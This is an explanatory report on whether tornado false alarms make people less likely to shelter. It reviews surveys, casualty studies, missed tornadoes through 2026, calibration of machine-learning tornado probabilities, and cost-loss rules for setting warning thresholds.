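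Two surveys of students offer weak evidence that people who perceive more false alarms are less likely to take shelter. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a large Nebraska university. Lim and colleagues report that these students estimated the false alarm ratio at 45% on average, and that those who gave higher estimates were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of Lim and colleagues' own finding. Many of the students preferred to confirm the danger before sheltering, and some said they would never shelter. *Perceptions of tornadoes, tornado risk, and tornado safety actions* (Jauernic and Van Den Broeke, 2016) had found the same preference for confirmation among 613 Nebraska undergraduates. Students in dormitories may have unusually good shelter and little experience of deciding for a household, so it is unclear how far these results apply to families.

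In *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave 155 people hypothetical warning maps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2016) identify them as Texas A&M University students in *Individuals' Responses to Tornado Warning Polygons*. According to Lim and colleagues, students with more experience of false alarms were very slightly less likely to expect to shelter at once, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 155 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant. Trainor and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.2 between the official false-alarm ratio and sheltering, so Lindell and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of similar size.

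### What survivors of two tornadoes did

Surveys can show whether people sheltered, but they reveal little about why someone didn't. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two EF3 tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. The first hit Adel before dawn and killed 11 people, and the second hit Albany that afternoon and killed five. The local NWS office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, so residents had reason to be tired of them.

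Demuth and colleagues defined complacency strictly, as ignoring the threat and being unwilling to prepare for it, and found it in only one of the 23 people. The others followed the forecasts on phones and television, watched the sky, called relatives or moved to a safer place. One man measured the distance from his house to the nearest trees to choose the safest room. A woman in Adel hated to wake her daughter for what might be nothing, but kept phoning until she answered. The daughter's family moved to an older part of the house, and the tornado then damaged the bedrooms where they had been sleeping.

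The exception was a man the researchers call Frank. He received the Albany warning on his phone, but he had been through many warnings before, and the tornadoes had "always gone around us". His wife told him to join her in the hallway, but he stayed in his recliner. The tornado killed his next-door neighbour, and Frank said afterwards that he would listen next time.

Many of the others took the threat seriously but could not protect themselves well. Neither of the mobile-home parks where people died had a storm shelter. A survey that counts only whether people sheltered might record such residents as having ignored the warning. If mobile homes are more common where the false alarm ratio is high, that mistake would look like a cry-wolf effect.

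The interviews can't show how common complacency is. They included only survivors, so they missed anyone who ignored the warning and died. The strict definition leaves out people who take a warning seriously but wait too long for confirmation. Survivors may also describe their behaviour as more careful than it was, especially after neighbours have died.

### The studies compared

| Study | People | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result | Main weakness |
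|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 by telephone, 17 counties | Official county ratio; own impression | Action in a recent storm | Less sheltering with a higher official ratio; no link with impressions | Few counties; 11% response rate |
| Lim and colleagues | About 4,000 online in the Southeast | Official county ratio; own impression | Action after a past alert | No link with the official ratio; slightly more action among people who perceived more false alarms | Old memories; watches mixed with warnings |
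| Ripberger and colleagues | Large survey in tornado-prone regions | Impression of accuracy | Choice in a hypothetical warning | Lower trust, then weaker response | Intentions only |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | 640 Nebraska students | Own impression | Likelihood of seeking shelter | Less sheltering among students who perceived more false alarms | Students at one university |
| Lindell and colleagues | 155 Texas students | Past experience | Expected response to a map | Very weak negative link, not significant | Small sample; intentions only |
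| Demuth and colleagues | 23 survivors in Georgia | None | Account of a real tornado | One person ignored the threat | Survivors only |

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Only Trainor's and Lim's teams compared official false alarm ratios with what people said they had actually done. Most of the others relied on people's impressions of how often warnings were false, which bear little relation to the official ratio. But even the studies of impressions conflict. People who perceived more false alarms acted less in Nebraska, slightly more in the Southeast, and about the same in the 17 counties Trainor and colleagues studied.

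Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues report that 75% to 90% of people in earlier studies said they would act on the next tornado warning, while 43% to 79% had acted in studies done after real warnings. Part of the gap exists because researchers don't agree on what counts as action. Both the 43% and the 79% come from Miran and colleagues' study of three warnings in Oklahoma City. The city's record of false alarms was probably similar each time, so differences in the storm, the time of day or the wording of the warning may have changed the response by 36 percentage points. In the example based on Trainor and colleagues' model, adding ten points to the false alarm ratio changed the response by eight points.

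County averages hide differences in what households have experienced, because warnings often cover only part of a county. Suppose each of a county's 13 warnings in Lim and colleagues' five-year period covered about a quarter of the homes. A typical family would have been warned about three times. The chance that all three warnings were false is 68% in a county with a false alarm ratio of 88%, and 47% in a county with a ratio of 78%. Many families in the two counties would therefore have had the same experience, even though the ratios differ by ten points. This mismatch between county ratios and household experience would make a real effect look smaller than it is, so Lim and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than the narrow ranges suggest. The mismatch also makes the large effect in Trainor and colleagues' survey harder to believe.

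Differences between regions could explain that effect. The Southeast has many mobile homes, and its frequent, brief, weak tornadoes are harder to warn about accurately. Suppose that in the Southeast 88% of warnings are false and 40% of people shelter, while on the Plains 70% are false and 60% shelter because more homes have basements. Even if the false alarm ratio had no effect on anyone within either region, a study that pooled the two would find that people shelter less where false alarms are more common. Lim and colleagues controlled for state and type of home, and found no effect of the official ratio. Trainor and colleagues controlled for age, race, family plans and several other factors, but not for region, type of home or the strength of the storm.

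A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. Lim and colleagues cite one by LeClerc and Joslyn on winter weather, in which lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance with warnings. But participants in such an experiment face no danger to their families or homes. For real tornadoes, the best available design would be repeated interviews with the same households, before and after false alarms. Trainor's and Lim's teams both recommended this, but no such study of tornado warnings appears to have been published.

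### Could false alarms change behaviour without people noticing?

Trainor and colleagues found that the official false alarm ratio predicted whether people sheltered. Oddly, people's own estimates of the ratio did not match it and did not predict sheltering. If the link between the official ratio and sheltering is real, something other than a conscious count of false alarms would have to explain it.

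The question may have been too crude. Nearly two-thirds of respondents chose 1 or 2 on the ten-point scale, and the researchers then grouped the answers into low, medium and high. Most people ended up in the same group, which left little variation to compare with behaviour. People may know more about local warnings than a single rating could capture.

People could also come to expect nothing to happen without calling past warnings false alarms. Someone who considers a warning justified if a funnel cloud stayed aloft will report few false alarms, but may still have learned that tornadoes rarely reach their street after a warning. Frank's experience fits this. The tornadoes had gone around him, but he didn't describe the earlier warnings as wrong, and some may have officially counted as successes. If this is how people learn, lowering the official false alarm ratio would help less than it seems,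 because even when a warning is correct, the tornado misses most of the homes the warning covers.

Ignoring warnings out of habit takes even less thought. A person who stays on the sofa through three warnings and comes to no harm learns that staying put works, whether or not a tornado touched down somewhere in the county. The habit could grow stronger with each warning, even if the person never forms an opinion about how accurate the warnings are.

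False alarms might also affect people through their neighbours. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 443 people said they had not acted because no one else was taking action. In Albany, Demuth and colleagues interviewed a man who had stayed home through every storm in 19 years, but left for his grandmother's brick house after a neighbour ran to her car and told his family to go. If false alarms had made that neighbour less concerned, he might have stayed home even if his own view of warnings had not changed.

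Repeated warnings could instead make people more likely to take shelter by giving them practice. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Armstrong helping strengthen impact of severe weather alerts* describes a more recent survey in which people with past tornado experience said they needed less than 15 minutes to prepare after a warning, while those without it wanted longer. Armstrong, the researcher, takes this as a sign that people who have been through a warning know what to do. But the survey did not separate false alarms from real tornadoes, and people who think they need only a few minutes might wait longer to start preparing.

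It is also possible that differences between counties produced Trainor and colleagues' result. If so, there is no effect for people's impressions to reflect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the same effect in casualty records, which do not depend on what people remember or admit to an interviewer.

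## Do false alarms cost lives, and do missed tornadoes cost more?

Tornadoes have killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, but no one has shown that the false alarms were the reason. People get no official warning of a missed tornado, though most missed tornadoes are weak. Whether false alarms or missed tornadoes do more harm depends on how much false alarms discourage people from sheltering, and on which additional tornadoes forecasters would catch by accepting more false alarms.

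### False alarms and casualties

The economists Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They calculated the recent false alarm ratio in the area around each tornado, then tested whether tornadoes in areas with high ratios caused more casualties than similar tornadoes elsewhere. A ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they changed the size of the area or the length of the period.

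*The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) details one version of the analysis, which covers about 20,600 tornadoes. The local false alarm ratio is the share of warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months that were false. Its coefficient for deaths is 0.784, and its standard deviation is 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. A ratio one standard deviation higher therefore goes with about 10% more expected deaths (e^(0.784 × 0.117) ≈ 1.10), with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. This increase is smaller than any of the 2009 estimates. Expected injuries are 9% higher.

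The model controls for the tornado's strength, path length, time of day and month, and for the notice people received. It also controls for population density, mobile homes, income, age, education and other characteristics of the counties in the path. An indicator for each year accounts for national changes, such as the spread of the internet.

The model has no indicator for each state, however, so its estimate of the effect of false alarms could reflect lasting differences between states, a problem that also affects Trainor and colleagues' survey. A state with few basements and many hard-to-predict tornadoes could have more false alarms and more deaths even if everyone there obeyed every warning. Recent weather could also bias the estimate. After a bad tornado season, a state's false-alarm ratio is usually low because many of its warnings came true, and its residents may be unusually alert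 because they have just seen the damage.

The data also do not record whether anyone took shelter. The economists observed false alarm ratios and casualties, and inferred that people had ignored warnings. Survey evidence for that inference is mixed. Trainor and colleagues found less sheltering where the official false alarm ratio was higher, while Lim and colleagues found no link.

The estimates for deaths also depend on very few events. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of them caused half the deaths. In the same model, six to ten minutes of lead time was associated with 51% fewer deaths than no warning, but 16 to 20 minutes was associated with 57% more. Sutter and Simmons suspect that this anomaly comes from a handful of very deadly tornadoes that forecasters had warned of well in advance. One struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987 and killed 30 people. The warning came 22 minutes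 ahead, but the Spanish-language television networks that residents watched did not broadcast it.

If a few disasters can make long warning times look deadly, they can also distort the estimated effect of false alarms on deaths. The injury estimates are more reliable because nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone. In those estimates, long warning times appear to reduce injuries, while false alarms still appear to increase them.

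### A second analysis, and the view from 2011

Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found the same pattern in tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. Their simpler model predicts casualties from the number of people in the path, the tornado's strength, the share of people in mobile homes, the local false alarm ratio, and whether there was a warning. A false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 6% more casualties, and the increase was similar in the years after warnings stopped covering whole counties. Having a warning was associated with 55% fewer casualties over the full period and about 43% fewer in the later years.

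This is only partly a replication, since the two datasets overlap by seven years and the second model leaves out the time of day and most features of the population. Cho and Kurdzo also appear to have averaged each place's false alarm ratio over long periods, so the ratio for a 2008 tornado partly reflects warnings issued as late as 2017. Later false alarms can't have affected how residents responded in 2008, so the ratio may reflect the kind of place more than what its residents had experienced.

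People who worked through the 2011 season have been more certain. After the Joplin tornado, the NWS concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where nearly 80% of warnings had been false, told the newspaper he had no doubt that the high false alarm ratio killed people that year. Alabama lost 252 people on 27 April, when some warnings came 40 minutes ahead. But the tornadoes that day were exceptionally violent, and no one can say how many people would have died if earlier warnings had been more accurate.

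### Which tornadoes forecasters miss

Forecasters rarely miss the most violent tornadoes. Cho and Kurdzo counted a tornado as warned if forecasters issued a warning at any time before it ended. The table's last column applies their percentages to their tornado counts.

| Rating | Tornadoes, 1998–2017 | Share warned | Approximate number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF0 | 15,872 | 67% | 5,240 |
| EF1 | 8,376 | 70% | 2,510 |
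| EF2 | 2,543 | 84% | 410 |
| EF3 | 780 | 95% | 40 |
| EF4 | 171 | 98% | 3 |
| EF5 | 19 | 100% | 0 |

About 95% of the missed tornadoes were EF0 or EF1, but stronger tornadoes are far deadlier. Sutter and Simmons estimate that a tornado rated 2 causes about 105 times as many deaths as an otherwise identical one rated 0, and one rated 3 about 545 times as many. Weighted by those figures, the 410 missed EF2 tornadoes would account for more than a third of the expected deaths, about as many as the 7,750 weaker ones combined. This estimate is rough, and probably too low for the strong tornadoes because they also tend to have longer paths.

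### An unwarned tornado in Tennessee

One of those dangerous misses came on 7 August 2023, when an EF2 tornado crossed the suburbs west of Knoxville, Tennessee. It was on the ground for six minutes in the early afternoon, passed over an apartment complex and displaced about 400 people, but no one was hurt. A tornado watch was in force, and forecasters issued a series of severe thunderstorm warnings but no tornado warning. For *Tornadoes Without Warning*, Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 residents of the county within six weeks of the tornado and interviewed four television weathercasters.

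Their survey suggests that the other alerts were a poor substitute for a tornado warning. About 56% of respondents recalled the watch, but 82% of those who gave an opinion had still thought a tornado unlikely. The thunderstorm warnings reached 85% of respondents, of whom 87% thought a tornado unlikely. One of these warnings carried a "tornado possible" tag shortly before the tornado. Only 14 people said they had expected a tornado because a thunderstorm warning mentioned one, and only one of the four weathercasters remembered the tag. The weathercasters said viewers seldom act on a thunderstorm warning unless the tornado threat is strong.

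People who expected a tornado took more precautions after each alert than those who did not, although the difference in whether they acted at all was not statistically significant. After the thunderstorm warning, respondents took about one action on average, which could be as little as monitoring the situation.

Some respondents may have been describing an alert that arrived after the tornado had dissipated. The NWS sends a thunderstorm warning to mobile phones only if it carries a "destructive" tag, and forecasters didn't add that tag until the tornado was over. The researchers recruited through Facebook and flyers, and 85% of the respondents who gave their gender were women. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have sheltered if there had been a tornado warning. Most residents had never experienced a strong tornado in the county, and some might have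 doubted a tornado warning too.

### The missed tornadoes of 2026

Several tornadoes in 2026 renewed the argument about missed tornadoes. On 4 June, one touched down near Riley, Kansas, without a watch or advance warning. The day's outlook had given a 2% chance of a tornado near any point, and this was the only one reported in the state. The NWS told the county that some tornadoes form so quickly that forecasters depend more on spotters than on radar, according to JC Post's *NWS explains lack of advance warning before Riley Co. tornado* (2026). Residents phoned the emergency line and dispatchers activated the sirens, but a blown fuse kept them from sounding. County officials said the calls were the only warning available to people farther along the path. No one was injured.

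A forecast issued hours before the April outbreak near Kansas City gave no chance of tornadoes. That is a different kind of failure, and it doesn't show that local forecasters also failed to issue warnings once the storms had formed.

In the Southwest, the concern is about the warnings themselves. On 21 October, rotating storms crossed Arizona and neighbouring areas. The next day, Gerard (2026) wrote in *Severe thunderstorms cause significant impacts across Arizona* that radar and storm chasers' reports pointed to at least a few tornadoes, although the official map still showed none. A week later, KNAU's *National Weather Service confirms third tornado in northern Arizona* (2026) reported that the NWS had confirmed three there. Those tornadoes were not necessarily missed, and the complaints rest mainly on radar images that meteorologists shared among themselves. AI may not help much here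 soon, because TORP performs worst in the western states.

Experts disagree about whether staffing cuts are to blame. Morris reports that some meteorologists expect further cuts to create new blind spots, and William Gallus, a meteorologist at Iowa State University, told Dineen that the Storm Prediction Center's forecasts seemed to be imperfect more often than usual. Gerard thinks the loss of experienced meteorologists did not help, but that the decline began long before they left. He blames the agency for coming to see tornado warnings as a solved problem, letting training dwindle and being slow to adopt new tools. Every local office now warns for every hazard, and he would replace that system with teams of specialists. Settling the dispute would require detection rates for 2025 and 2026, adjusted for the kinds of storms that occurred.

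### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a tornado warning protects people only if forecasters issue it and people then shelter, so that the share protected is the detection rate times the response rate. With 70% detection and half of people sheltering, 35 of every 100 people in the path are protected. If the office lowers its warning threshold and detects 80%, it protects 40, provided that people respond as before. The gain disappears if the response rate falls by 12.5%, from 50% to 43.75%. The break-even fall is 12.5% whatever the starting response rate, because 70 ÷ 80 is 0.875.

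If the office raised detection from 70% to 80%, its false alarm ratio would rise from about 76% to 80%, under the assumptions Brooks and Correia used for forecasters' skill before 2012. Trainor and colleagues' survey, which found the largest effect, implies that this four-point increase would reduce sheltering from 50 people in 100 to about 47.

| Scenario | Detection | Share who shelter | Protected, per 100 people |
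|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 70% | 50% | 35 |
| Lower threshold, no cry-wolf effect | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Lower threshold, effect from Trainor's survey | 80% | 47% | 38 |
| Lower threshold, break-even | 80% | 43.75% | 35 |

Sheltering falls by 6% in the third row, about half the limit. The ratio would have to rise by about eight points, rather than four, to cancel the gain. Lim and colleagues' survey implies no loss. The margin is smaller where few people shelter to begin with. If only 20 in 100 sheltered and 60 did nothing, the same four-point rise would cut sheltering by about 13%, just past the limit.

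Most of the casualty estimates suggest that detecting more tornadoes would help more than the extra false alarms would hurt. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that the extra detection would reduce casualties by about 9% and the extra false alarms would add back about 2%. Sutter and Simmons's 2010 figure implies about 3% more deaths from the false alarms. The 2009 estimates imply between 4% and 9% more, if a standard deviation was about 12 points there too, and an increase at the top of that range would cancel the whole gain from extra detection.

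### Why the simple calculation may flatter extra warnings

The calculation treats all tornadoes alike. Extra warnings would mostly catch weaker tornadoes, because forecasters already warn of about 95% of those rated EF3 or higher, but any loss of trust would apply to every warning, including those for the most violent storms. If detection of these stronger tornadoes could rise only from 95% to 97%, a fall in response of just over 2% would cancel the gain for the people in their paths.

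The same trade-off can be calculated separately for stronger and weaker tornadoes. Suppose 100 people will die unless they shelter, 60 of them in the path of tornadoes rated EF3 or higher and 40 in the path of weaker ones. At the current threshold, half of those who are warned shelter, which saves 28.5 people from the stronger tornadoes and 14 from the weaker ones, or 42.5 in all. At the lower threshold, 47% shelter, which saves about 27.4 and 15, or 42.4 in all. Without a cry-wolf effect, the lower threshold would save 45. The numbers are invented, but they show that a cry-wolf effect too small to matter in the first calculation can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold in this one.

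Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally, so the NWS could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. This also weakens the case for raising the warning threshold, as forecasters did after 2011. Simmons has nonetheless defended the effort to cut false alarms, telling The Christian Science Monitor that a tornado is more likely to kill where the false alarm ratio is above average.

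Their 2010 chapter fits less well with the idea that the benefit of more warning and the harm from more false alarms cancel out. It estimates that giving an ideal warning for every tornado that had five minutes' notice or less would cut deaths by 21%, but notes that existing technology could not do this without raising the false alarm ratio, which would add casualties. By the chapter's coefficient, the ratio would have to rise by 30 percentage points to cancel a 21% gain, but it was already 74% in 2004 and cannot exceed 100%. However, that coefficient was estimated from ordinary differences between states and may not hold at such extremes, since people might stop responding altogether if almost every warning were false.

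Forecasters issue tornado emergencies, the most serious alerts, only once they believe a tornado is on the ground. Just 3% have been false alarms, according to *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025). All three false alarms came from a single storm in Arkansas, where strong winds and poor visibility probably led to mistaken damage reports. But the emergencies covered only 18% of fatal tornadoes, so an office that warned only when it was this sure would miss most of them.

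False alarms also take up people's time, even if they cause no deaths. Sutter and Simmons valued the hours Americans spent under tornado warnings at $3 billion a year, about two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. They counted everyone in the warned counties, including people who didn't shelter. Cho and Kurdzo used the smaller modern warning areas and assumed that 40% of people shelter. They put the cost of sheltering for false alarms at $264 million a year, compared with $2.2 billion for deaths and injuries.

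Both pairs of researchers see better information as the solution, because it can reduce missed tornadoes and false alarms at once. Cho and Kurdzo cite a 2015 experiment in which 30 NWS forecasters, in three groups of ten, worked through the same storms with radar updates about every five, two or one minutes. On a cluster of rotating storms, the group with the slowest updates had a detection rate of 10% and a false alarm ratio of 50%, while the group with the fastest had 80% and 33%. Faster updates made no difference on an isolated rotating storm, which every group handled perfectly, and hardly any on a line of storms, where almost everyone missed the tornadoes. Three tornado-producing storms are too few to predict national results. Cho and Kurdzo still used the experiment to estimate that faster scanning would reduce casualties from about 915 a year to 880, mostly through fewer false alarms.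 That estimate holds only if false alarms cause casualties.

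## How should a model's probability be turned into a decision to warn, and its effects checked?

Before an office uses a model's probability to decide on warnings, it needs to know whether the probability is accurate. Someone then has to choose how high the probability must be to issue a warning, based on how much harm a false alarm causes and how much a correct warning prevents. Even a sensible threshold relies on guesses about how forecasters and the public will react, so the tool's effects need to be measured once it is in use. NOAA has done little of this.

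### Testing and repairing a probability

To test calibration, researchers group past storms by the probability the model gave them and count how many in each group produced a tornado. A reliability diagram plots the model's probability along the bottom and the observed tornado frequency up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the probabilities are too high. For example, storms given a 60% probability might produce tornadoes only 30% of the time.

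| Model's probability | Storms | Storms with a tornado | Observed frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 200 | 44 | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 16 | 16% | 20% |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 85% |

The Brier score is the average, over all storms, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a tornado, 0 for none). A storm given a 60% probability has a squared error of 0.16 if it produces a tornado and 0.36 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and the model in the table scores 0.105.

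The last column shows a common correction called isotonic regression. It replaces each probability with the observed tornado frequency, but never gives a storm a lower figure than one the model rated below it. Storms given 50% produced tornadoes less often than storms given 40%, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 20% (60 tornadoes in 300 storms). The Brier score improves to 0.077. The correction is guaranteed to improve the score somewhat on the storms used to make it, so a fair test needs different storms.

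Isotonic regression can also improve the reliability diagram. Most models can give any probability between 0 and 1, so researchers have to choose how to group the forecasts, and different choices can produce different diagrams. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses isotonic regression to set the groups instead.

The neural network in *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (2024), which introduced the TorNet collection of radar samples, was overconfident when it gave tornado likelihoods between 0.2 and 0.7, and underconfident above 0.8. The researchers fitted an isotonic correction to predictions on storms held out of training, which improved the Brier score on a separate test set from 0.0423 to 0.0404. About 6.3% of the test samples had a tornado, so giving every sample a 6.3% chance would have scored 0.059. Most of the network's advantage over that baseline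 therefore came from distinguishing storms with tornadoes from those without, and only a little from the correction.

*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) also used the method, with the Warn-on-Forecast System. It too fitted the method to held-out predictions, because a model usually performs better on its training data than it will in use.

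Isotonic regression works well only if storms with higher scores are more likely to produce tornadoes, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out. It also needs plenty of data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the calibration error shrinks toward zero as the number of cases grows, but halving the proven upper limit on that error takes at least 64 times as many cases, although the actual error may fall faster.

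### Why calibration alone does not reduce false alarms

Calibration changes the probabilities assigned to storms but not their order. Suppose an office warns on every storm in the table that the model gives at least 60%. It issues 100 warnings, 48 of which are false alarms. After calibration, the same 100 storms have probabilities of at least 30%, so if the office lowers its threshold to 30%, it issues the same warnings.

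If the office keeps the threshold at 60%, the correction raises its real threshold without improving the model. The office then warns on only the 40 highest-rated storms and has six false alarms, but it misses 18 more tornadoes, and its detection rate drops from 42% to 27%.

Reducing false alarms without missing more tornadoes requires a model that ranks storms better, which recalibration cannot achieve. Ranking is hardest for the storms that matter most, those that prompt forecasters to issue false alarms. The TorNet network had an area under the curve of 0.92 when distinguishing tornadoes from randomly chosen storms, but 0.79 when distinguishing them from storms that had drawn a false alarm from a human forecaster.

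A model's probabilities can also be accurate nationally but wrong in a particular region. Suppose it gives 1,000 storms a 50% chance of producing a tornado, and 500 of them do. If 900 of the storms were on the Plains and 477 of those produced tornadoes, the rate there was 53%. The other 100 storms were in the West, and only 23 of them produced tornadoes. A western forecaster who relied on the 50% figure would expect about twice as many tornadoes as occurred.

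A correction fitted mostly to Plains storms may also fail when a hurricane comes ashore because, as Erickson and colleagues note, tornadoes that form in tropical cyclones often look different on radar from those over land. Separate corrections for each region or storm type would help, but some have few examples, as TORP's developers found in the West.

A model's probabilities also depend on how common tornadoes are in its data. The TorNet researchers warn that theirs reflect a collection in which tornadoes make up a far larger share of storms than a forecaster would see. If that share were 2% in daily use instead of the collection's 6.3%, and the storms were otherwise alike, the odds of a tornado would be about 0.3 times as high. A probability of 50%, calibrated on the collection, would then correspond to about a 23% chance of a tornado.

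### The cost-loss rule

Once the probability is right, a simple rule gives the threshold. Let *p* be the probability of a tornado, *C* the cost of acting on a warning and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the tornado came. An office that warns incurs *C* either way. An office that stays silent loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pL*. Warning is the better choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

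*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply cost-loss reasoning to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering a cry costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10%, even though most of his cries could be false alarms.

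For a tornado, *L* should include only the harm that sheltering prevents, so it excludes damage to buildings, which a warning can't prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning leads 4,000 people to shelter for half an hour and their time is worth $15 an hour. The warning then costs $30,000. Suppose also that sheltering prevents an average of one death for every 50 warnings that are followed by a tornado, and that society values a life at $10 million. *L* is then $10 million ÷ 50, or $200,000, so the threshold is 30,000 ÷ 200,000, or 15%.

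The threshold is much lower for a storm that could produce a violent tornado. If sheltering would prevent one death in every five cases, the loss avoided is $2 million and the threshold is 1.5%. A good decision therefore requires an estimate of how strong the tornado might be, but TORP estimates only the probability that one exists.

The threshold for issuing a warning does not depend on how many people ignore warnings, as long as that share stays fixed. If only half as many people shelter, the cost of sheltering and the loss it avoids both fall by half, so their ratio stays the same. The threshold changes only if false alarms alter how people respond to later warnings.

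### When each false alarm weakens the next warning

Let *D* be the value of the future protection lost because of one false alarm. Warning now costs *C*, plus *D* if no tornado comes, which has probability 1 − *p*. The office should warn when *pL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Rearranging gives

*p* > (*C* + *D*) ÷ (*L* + *D*)

To estimate *D* in the same example, suppose that a false alarm affects the response to the next ten warnings, three of which are correct. Those ten warnings prevent $600,000 of harm and cost $300,000 in sheltering, for a net benefit of $300,000. If the false alarm makes people 10% less likely to respond to them, *D* is $30,000.

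| Fall in later response after one false alarm | Value lost (*D*) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% |
| 1% | $3,000 | 16% |
| 4% | $12,000 | 20% |
| 10% | $30,000 | 26% |
| 30% | $90,000 | 41% |

The 4% row roughly matches Trainor and colleagues' survey. In a county where seven of the last ten warnings were false, one more false alarm raises the false alarm ratio by nearly three points, and their model predicts that sheltering falls from 50 people in 100 to 48. Lim and colleagues' survey, which found no link between the official ratio and people's actions, supports the first row. On these figures, the evidence on complacency justifies raising the threshold by at most five points. But the dollar amounts are invented, and a town that distrusted warnings as deeply as Carnation did could belong in the bottom row.

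Missed tornadoes may also damage trust, which would bring the threshold back down. If each miss also reduced the value of future protection by $12,000, the 20% threshold would fall to about 19%.

Roulston and Smith found that the best threshold can be much higher when people's response depends on it. In their simplest case, every forecast probability is equally common, acting costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a 30% threshold gets a 30% response. With a threshold *t*, the share of events that get a warning is 1 − *t*², and the share that people act on is *t*(1 − *t*²). The second share is highest at *t* = 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero.

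Roulston and Smith also tried a milder effect, in which a 1% threshold gets a response of about 40% and a 30% threshold gets about 79%. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. These results come from assumed response curves, and high probabilities are much rarer for tornadoes than in either example. When they made confident forecasts rare and the public very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold saved less than 5%.

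They argue that every yes-or-no warning relies on assumptions about costs, losses and people's patience with false alarms. They think forecasters should state and defend those assumptions or publish only probabilities.

### Who should set the threshold?

With a fixed national threshold, a storm would not gain or lose a warning by crossing a boundary between offices. Such a threshold might also improve on current practice. Holiday and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bentley and colleagues of a simple national rule based on a rotation speed of at least 30 knots and a loose test of the surrounding air. Applied to storms from 2016 to 2018, the rule would have detected 68% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 63%, better than the actual warnings on both counts. But testing a rule on past storms doesn't involve the missing data and time pressure of issuing live warnings.

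A national threshold doesn't account for differences between places in the model's accuracy and the value of a warning. If storms that TORP rates at 50% produce tornadoes at different rates in California and Oklahoma, the solution is to recalibrate TORP for California, not to change the threshold. A different threshold is needed where, for example, most people in a county live in mobile homes, because sheltering may be harder for them (they have to drive somewhere) and may also save more lives.

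Each office would be slow to find its own threshold by trial and error. The average office issues about 25 tornado warnings a year, so it would need about 13 years to measure its false alarm ratio to within five percentage points. Over a shorter period, it could easily mistake a run of bad luck for a bad threshold.

Forecasters currently use their own discretion to decide whether to warn. They can use information that a radar model lacks, such as a spotter's report, but they weigh the same evidence differently. Holiday and colleagues cite 2022 research by Kim and colleagues, which found that forecasters' personal thresholds vary and that trust in a storm chaser's report can affect the decision. Discretion may partly explain the wide differences between offices.

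No published trial appears to have compared these three approaches. The most promising option is probably to combine them, with the NWS calibrating the model for each region, publishing the costs and losses behind a recommended threshold, and letting forecasters depart from it if they record why. The NWS could then use the records to check whether those departures improve on the recommendation. NOAA's plans include part of this. It told the evaluators that it is working to build probabilities into the warning software as a "recommender", to make warnings more consistent, accurate and timely.

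### What NOAA has and has not measured

Bewley and colleagues' 2025 evaluation for the inspector general found that NOAA had moved ten tornado research projects into operations since 2020 but had not measured the effect of any of them on warnings. NOAA's policy on moving research into use gives no guidance on evaluating a project afterward, and officials said the agency lacked the expertise for such evaluations. One of the ten projects was missing from the database that is supposed to track NOAA's research. The agency also kept no systematic record of research that had reached forecasters by a less formal route.

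The evaluators also found that the NWS had no data on how the public responds to its messages, although it reviews individual storms with emergency managers and other partners. Officials said they lacked the staff and resources to measure this formally. The NWS was planning a survey of its partners, but the evaluators concluded that its questions would not show how the public responds to tornado warnings.

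In its May 2025 reply, NOAA agreed with five of the six recommendations and partly agreed with the other. On new tools, it said it already had after-storm reviews and meetings with local partners, and could develop a more systematic approach. It gave no date for doing so, and said it would first confirm which ten projects the evaluators meant. On public response, it promised to assess its communication, outreach and decision support together, because it considers their effects inseparable.

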